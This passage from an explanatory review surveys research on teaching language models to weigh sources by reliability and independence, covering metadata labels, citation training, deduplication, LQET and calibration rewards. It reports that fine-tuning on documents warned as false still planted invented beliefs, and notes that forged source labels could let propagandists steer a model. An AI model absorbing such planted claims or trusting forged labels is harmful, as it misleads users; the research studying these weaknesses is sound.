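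Labels can also hurt performance. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial text generated by formal grammars. Models trained with labels were worse than ordinary models at inferring a text's hidden properties from a short prompt, though they caught up when the prompt was longer. The same weakness could affect short factual questions such as "What year did the museum open?"

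At least one developer already labels training documents at scale. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on a large open model, describes putting each document's content type, language, domain and source before its text to make training more efficient.

Source-aware training instead aims to make a model cite the documents it learned from. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, gave identifiers to 100,000 short documents about invented people and trained a small model on them. They then fine-tuned it to answer questions about half of the documents and cite the supporting one, and tested it on the other half. When the identifier followed every sentence, the model answered 88.8% of the test questions correctly and cited the right document for 47.3% of its correct answers. Citation was poor when the identifier appeared only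 at the start, where MeCo puts its labels. Repeating the identifier lengthened the training text by about 80%. Another version avoided the repetition by putting the identifier once at the end and teaching the model to recite the rest of the document before citing it.

Each fact in that experiment appeared in only one document, so sources never contradicted or confirmed each other. A model that could cite the register for 1912 and the forum for 1913 would let users check both sources, even if the model itself were no better at choosing between the years. *Cite Pretrain* (2025) extends the approach to Wikipedia, web pages and scientific papers. It first merges near-duplicates so that each document has one stable identifier. Unless developers keep a list of the merged pages, merging removes the evidence that a text was copied and who copied it.

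These methods improve efficiency, control of the output and citation. To test their effect on conflicts between sources, researchers could train two models on the same contradictory documents, one with the documents' addresses included and one without, and then ask both the same questions with no address.

### When training ignores the label

Fine-tuning experiments give reason to doubt that a label alone will work. In *Believe It or Not*, labelling claims as false failed to prevent belief in most of them. Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) later used much stronger warnings in *Negation Neglect*. They fine-tuned a large Qwen model on documents presenting one of six invented claims, such as that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. Several sentences before and after each document warned that the story was false.

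Training on the documents with warnings raised average belief in the claims from 2.5% to 88.6%, compared with 92.4% when the documents had no warnings. When the researchers put the same documents in the prompt instead, belief was only 15.3%. Labelling the claims as fiction also failed to prevent belief. The blog post *Your Safety Fine-Tuning Data May Be Teaching the Wrong Lessons* reports that attributing them to unreliable sources, the kind of label that matters most here, failed as well.

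Putting the denial in the claim itself did work. When the training documents stated that Sheeran did not win, belief was 0% for one of the two claims tested and 7% for the other. In an informal follow-up, the LessWrong user gabeorosan found that naming a known fiction author, or quoting an expert who denied the claim, lowered belief more than just stating that the document was false.

One of the study's authors suggests that models have seen too few documents with such warnings to learn how to use them. Training on many such documents, along with text that contradicts them, might help, as it did with Krasheninnikov and colleagues' random tags. But when the *Negation Neglect* team tried a small version of this, the results were mixed or negative.

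### Removing duplicates and low-quality text

Developers already remove many copies before training. Fan and colleagues cite C4 and RefinedWeb, two datasets drawn from huge web crawls, whose makers filtered out near-duplicate pages. Removing copies is the simplest way to stop a claim from gaining weight through repetition, but it can also remove independent reports that use the same words.

Suppose the register gives 1912 and eight forum posts all read "The museum opened in 1913." The table compares the correct probability of 1912, calculated from the earlier reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, with the predictions of a model that matches frequencies.

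| Origin of the eight posts | Right probability of 1912 | All posts kept | Duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One post and seven copies | 0.86 | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| Eight independent posts | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.50 |

Removing duplicates moves the model closer to the right answer in the first case, but in the second it replaces a justified preference for 1913 with a tie. Schuster and colleagues similarly argue that systems shouldn't remove duplicate documents without considering their sources.

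A filter that compares wording may also keep several paraphrases of one press release while deleting short, independent statements of the same date. Varied wording is still useful, because models need to see a fact in several forms to recall it reliably, as Khalifa and colleagues note. A better filter would keep one copy and record which sites carried the others. Two public collections, Dolma and RedPajama, provide identifiers for duplicates, according to Fan and colleagues, but using them to teach a model about lineage is an untested proposal.

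Filtering by quality is a crude form of weighting by reliability, since each page gets a weight of either one or zero. When Gao and colleagues kept the 70% of documents that a classifier rated highest, the average benchmark score rose from 55.7% to 56.0%. Such a filter can remove a local historian's correct date because the page is badly written. It also can't keep a site's pages on railways and remove its pages on museums unless it scores them separately.

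### Training a model to disregard repetition

Schuster and colleagues tried to remove repetition bias from a finished model, Gemma-3-4B. They made two copies of it, a teacher that stayed fixed and a student that they trained. Each example had a plain version, with two conflicting tables and their sources, and a version in which one of the tables appeared twice. They trained the student to minimize

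*L* = 0.2 × KL(teacher on plain ‖ student on plain) + 0.8 × KL(teacher on plain ‖ student on repeated)

KL is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two sets of probabilities. The first term keeps the student's answers to plain prompts close to the original model's. The second term has four times the weight and trains the student to answer the repeated version of a prompt as the teacher answers the plain one. If the teacher gives the registry's date a probability of 0.7, the student should give it 0.7 even when the rival table appears twice.

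The training data used newspapers and private individuals as sources, and the test used government agencies and social media users. Repetition shifted the original model's preference by 45.9 points when a government table conflicted with one that had no named source. Training reduced this shift to 9.55 points, a fall of 79.2%. The preference for the government without repetition fell from 29.6 to 21.5 points, so 72.5% of it remained. When the government table conflicted with one from a social media user, the shift fell from 33.2 to 7.2 points, and the preference for the government without repetition rose from 3.4 to 9.1 points.

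These figures come from combining the training with a prompt telling the model to consider how credible the sources are, so they don't measure the effect of the training alone. They are still much better than the earlier results from a warning against repetition. The improvement also extended to types of source that were not in the training data.

However, it addresses only half of the independence requirement. A student model can satisfy the second term by ignoring any table that repeats an earlier one, even if a second person checked the date separately. The loss includes no example in which an additional report should change the answer. It also uses the original model's preferences as the target, so if that model gives too much weight to a government agency, the student learns to do the same.

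### Imitating an ideal reasoner

In Bayesian teaching, a program calculates the probability that an ideal Bayesian reasoner would give, and training moves the model's answer towards it. Rewarding the true answer instead can train the model away from a sound judgement in a single example, such as when the evidence supports 1912 with a probability of 0.86 but the museum opened in 1913. These errors average out over many examples, but the ideal reasoner's probability is the right target in each one.

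*Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Qiu and colleagues as evidence that Bayesian teaching can improve a model's probabilistic reasoning. The paper's own experiment applies Bayesian teaching to sources with track records and then adds training on copied reports.

In one of their prompts, the question is whether a valve is open, and the starting probability is 0.65. Ava, who has been right in eight of ten earlier measurements, checks the valve and reports that it is open. Cleo then reads Ava's report and repeats it. The program estimates the reliability of a source with *c* correct and *w* incorrect measurements as

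*r* = (*c* + 1) / (*c* + *w* + 2)

which is 0.75 for Ava. Ava's report multiplies the odds by 3 and raises the probability to 0.85, and Cleo's leaves it there. If Dara, who was right six times in nine, now checks the valve and also finds it open, the probability should rise to 0.91.

The researchers first trained models to match an ideal reasoner's probabilities on prompts that contained no relayed reports. The models learned this task well but still counted relayed reports as new evidence. When eight relayed reports followed the original one, the log-odds of Qwen3-4B's answer moved by an average of 1.01, enough to take a probability from 50% to 73%.

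### Separating relays from new evidence

The researchers' solution, Latent Quotient Evidence Training (LQET), compares the model's answers to related prompts. Each set of prompts describes one situation in 14 ways, with reports added, repeated or reordered, and training uses 13 of them. The total loss is

*L* = *L*<sub>task</sub> + 4*L*<sub>invariance</sub> + 2*L*<sub>update</sub> + *L*<sub>order</sub>

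The task loss is the Bayesian teaching just described, applied to seven of the prompts. The invariance loss penalizes any change in the model's log-odds when the extra report is a relay or irrelevant to the question. The update loss penalizes the model for responding more or less strongly to a new observation than a Bayesian would, including when the observation comes after several relays. The order loss penalizes a change in the answer when the same reports appear in reverse order.

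Without the update loss, a model could satisfy the invariance loss by ignoring every added report. In one comparison, invariance training without the update loss left an error of 0.59 in the response to new evidence. Adding the update loss and the prompts it needs reduced the error to 0.41.

The table compares LQET with the task loss alone for two small models, each trained three times. The first two rows are in log-odds. The last row measures how strongly a model distinguished a copied report from a new one by the same author with the same result, where 1 is ideal and 0 means no distinction.

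| Measure | Qwen3-4B, task loss | Qwen3-4B, LQET | Phi-4-mini, task loss | Phi-4-mini, LQET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in response to new evidence | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Change after eight relays | 1.01 | 0.09 | 1.11 | 0.12 |
| Distinction between copied and new | 0.03 | 0.78 | 0.07 | 0.77 |

The last row shows that LQET did more than make the models unresponsive. But the comparison gives LQET an advantage, because the models trained on the task loss alone saw no relayed reports in training. None of the four methods Huang and colleagues compare applies the task loss to every prompt, including relays, so simply showing a model more examples of copying might have produced part of the gain.

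The method transferred well to new arrangements of reports. In Qwen, the error in the response to new evidence fell from 0.54 to 0.05 when chains of relays were longer than any in training, and from 0.57 to 0.18 with new subjects and source names. With unfamiliar starting probabilities and track records, this error fell only from 0.98 to 0.87, and the model's probabilities were slightly further from the right ones than without LQET.

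That failure probably occurred because every source in the training data had been right more often than wrong. The new records included sources that had been wrong more often than right, and a report from such a source should usually count against the answer it gives. The models seem to have learned how to handle relays better than how to weight a source by its track record.

LQET also assumes that the prompt's account of who copied whom is correct. The model is told explicitly whether each person made a new measurement, and it answers only yes or no. This kind of training may still be useful when giving a model the information is not enough. When Krishna and colleagues told GPT-5.5 that a paper came from a kidney trial already in the evidence, it stopped treating the paper as independent confirmation in all five attempts. A Qwen model given the same information still made the mistake all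 five times.

### Rewarding calibration and reported disagreement

A model that has worked out the right confidence also needs a reason to report it. Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence threshold *t*. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model is right with probability *p*, the expected score for answering is

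*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is positive only when *p* exceeds *t*. At a threshold of 0.75, a mistake costs three points. (The paper prints two, but its formula gives three.)

This rule separates two cases that ordinary grading treats alike. If four independent posts contradict the register, the probability of 1912 is 0.64 and answering would earn −0.44 points on average, so a model should abstain. If three of the posts are copies, the probability rises to 0.86 and answering would earn 0.43, so the model should answer. Kalai and colleagues propose the rule for benchmarks and have no training result for it, but developers could use the same score as a reward.

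Rewarding calibration does not automatically teach a model to detect copying. Suppose the two cases are equally common. A model that always gave the register's answer 75% confidence would be well calibrated, because the register would be right 75% of the time overall. With a reward based on squared error, a model that told the cases apart would score only slightly better, since its average squared error would fall from 0.188 to 0.176. Training on matched cases, as LQET does, teaches the distinction more directly.

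A model can also learn to report the conflict. In *Adaptive Question Answering*, Shaier, Kobren and Ogren (2024) gave five models documents with conflicting answers and tested whether they would report each answer with its source. On ambiguous questions, the best model gave both answers only 4.3% of the time without special prompting or training, and none of the models cited a document. Fine-tuning raised the rate of giving both answers by up to 33.3 percentage points, in a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. But when the questions required several steps of reasoning and irrelevant documents surrounded the useful ones, the highest rate of giving two correct answers was 17.3%.

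The researchers made many of these conflicts by replacing a correct name with a false one, and the desired response lists both without weighing them. This kind of training helps models meet the requirement to report disagreement but not the requirement to judge reliability. *ConflictScore* (2026), a measure of how models handle conflicting evidence, also treats all documents equally. Adding a preliminary step in which a model judged each document's trustworthiness barely changed accuracy on TruthfulQA, which went from 85.03% to 85.19%.

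A better reward would depend on whether the evidence justified a change of answer. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a review, points out that rewarding a model for following any supplied passage teaches something different from requiring it to reject misleading passages. It suggests pairing the same question with a verified update, a plausible false update and insufficient evidence, then counting both justified and unjustified changes of answer.

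### Information that training still lacks

All these methods need information that web text seldom provides, the first being a measure of reliability that does not come from agreement with other text. LQET's artificial sources have checked records, but most websites don't. *TRACE* (2025) describes a model trained to rate reliability from an article's content, including its evidence and consistency. The paper tests the model on sources that were not in the training data, so it couldn't rely on memorizing which outlets had good ratings. But a writer can imitate the look of good evidence, and a model trained on ratings also learns the raters' mistakes. Claims that someone later checks against the world, such as forecasts and election results, would provide a better record.

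Lineage is also missing, and using a model to supply it is risky. Jiao and colleagues gave 12 models a chain of reports, either as shuffled sentences or as an explicit list of who told whom. Some models identified every relay, while others labelled relayed reports as first-hand testimony. Any automatic record of lineage should therefore include a measure of its uncertainty.

None of these training methods teaches trust that varies by subject. Suppose a railway site has been right about 95 of 100 timetables but only two of five museum dates. Its combined record suggests a reliability of 0.92. If similar sites are right about museums 60% of the time, and that general rate counts as much as ten checks, a better estimate for its museum dates is

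(10 × 0.6 + 2) / (10 + 5) = 0.53

A program could generate training prompts with such records easily. Collecting enough checked claims about each subject for real sites would be much harder.

### Objections to training trust

Choosing which claims to check and what counts as correct would give a developer considerable influence over what millions of users read. Developers still have this influence if they leave models alone, because existing models already give more weight to some types of source, and developers already filter the pages used for training. Publishing the checked claims behind each estimate would at least let outsiders dispute them. On questions of value or interpretation that no check can settle, a model should describe the positions without calculating which one is right.

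Forged labels are a more practical danger. Gao and colleagues improved their model's scores by adding the invented address factquizmaster.com to questions, so a model can respond to an address that no real site uses. A propagandist could exploit a model that trusts any text labeled as coming from an official register. Developers could reduce the risk by having their own software attach the labels, using special tokens that users and web authors cannot write. Fan and colleagues already put special tokens around their labels, though for a different purpose. Protected labels would not stop someone from buying a respected site's old address or planting a false story on the site.

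Training could also entrench institutions that deserve less trust than they get, a risk that Schuster and colleagues' distillation carries. A track record is fairer if it includes recent checks, lets an unreliable institution lose weight, and still allows enough independent individuals to outweigh a reliable one. Such a record would not fully protect people whom few others have checked. The model's starting estimate of their reliability should be uncertain rather than low, and the model should mention a credible dissent even when it favours the official account.

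### Combinations that remain untested

A developer could combine several of these methods in sequence, though the combination is untested. During pretraining, the developer would attach protected labels for source, date and known copying to each document. Fine-tuning on checked claims would then teach the model that each source's accuracy differs by subject. Next, LQET would train the model on relays and new observations, along with examples of partial dependence from a generator like the one Shao and colleagues built. A final stage would reward calibrated answers that mention serious disagreements.

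The stages might interfere with each other. Training a model to rely on lineage records could make forged records more likely to mislead it, so the training examples should include cases where the records are missing or false. Rewarding a model for mentioning every disagreement could give fringe claims more attention than they deserve.

Researchers could test the early stages with little compute by training small models on artificial biographies that contradict each other and have labelled sources, with the same number of documents for each claim. One pair of corpora would swap the two sources' records of accuracy on other facts. Another pair would differ only in whether the agreeing biographies were copies or independent reports. The researchers would then ask the models about the disputed facts without naming any source. If the answers followed the accuracy records and gave less weight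 to copies, training would have changed which claims the models learned as facts, not just how they respond to prompts that name a source.
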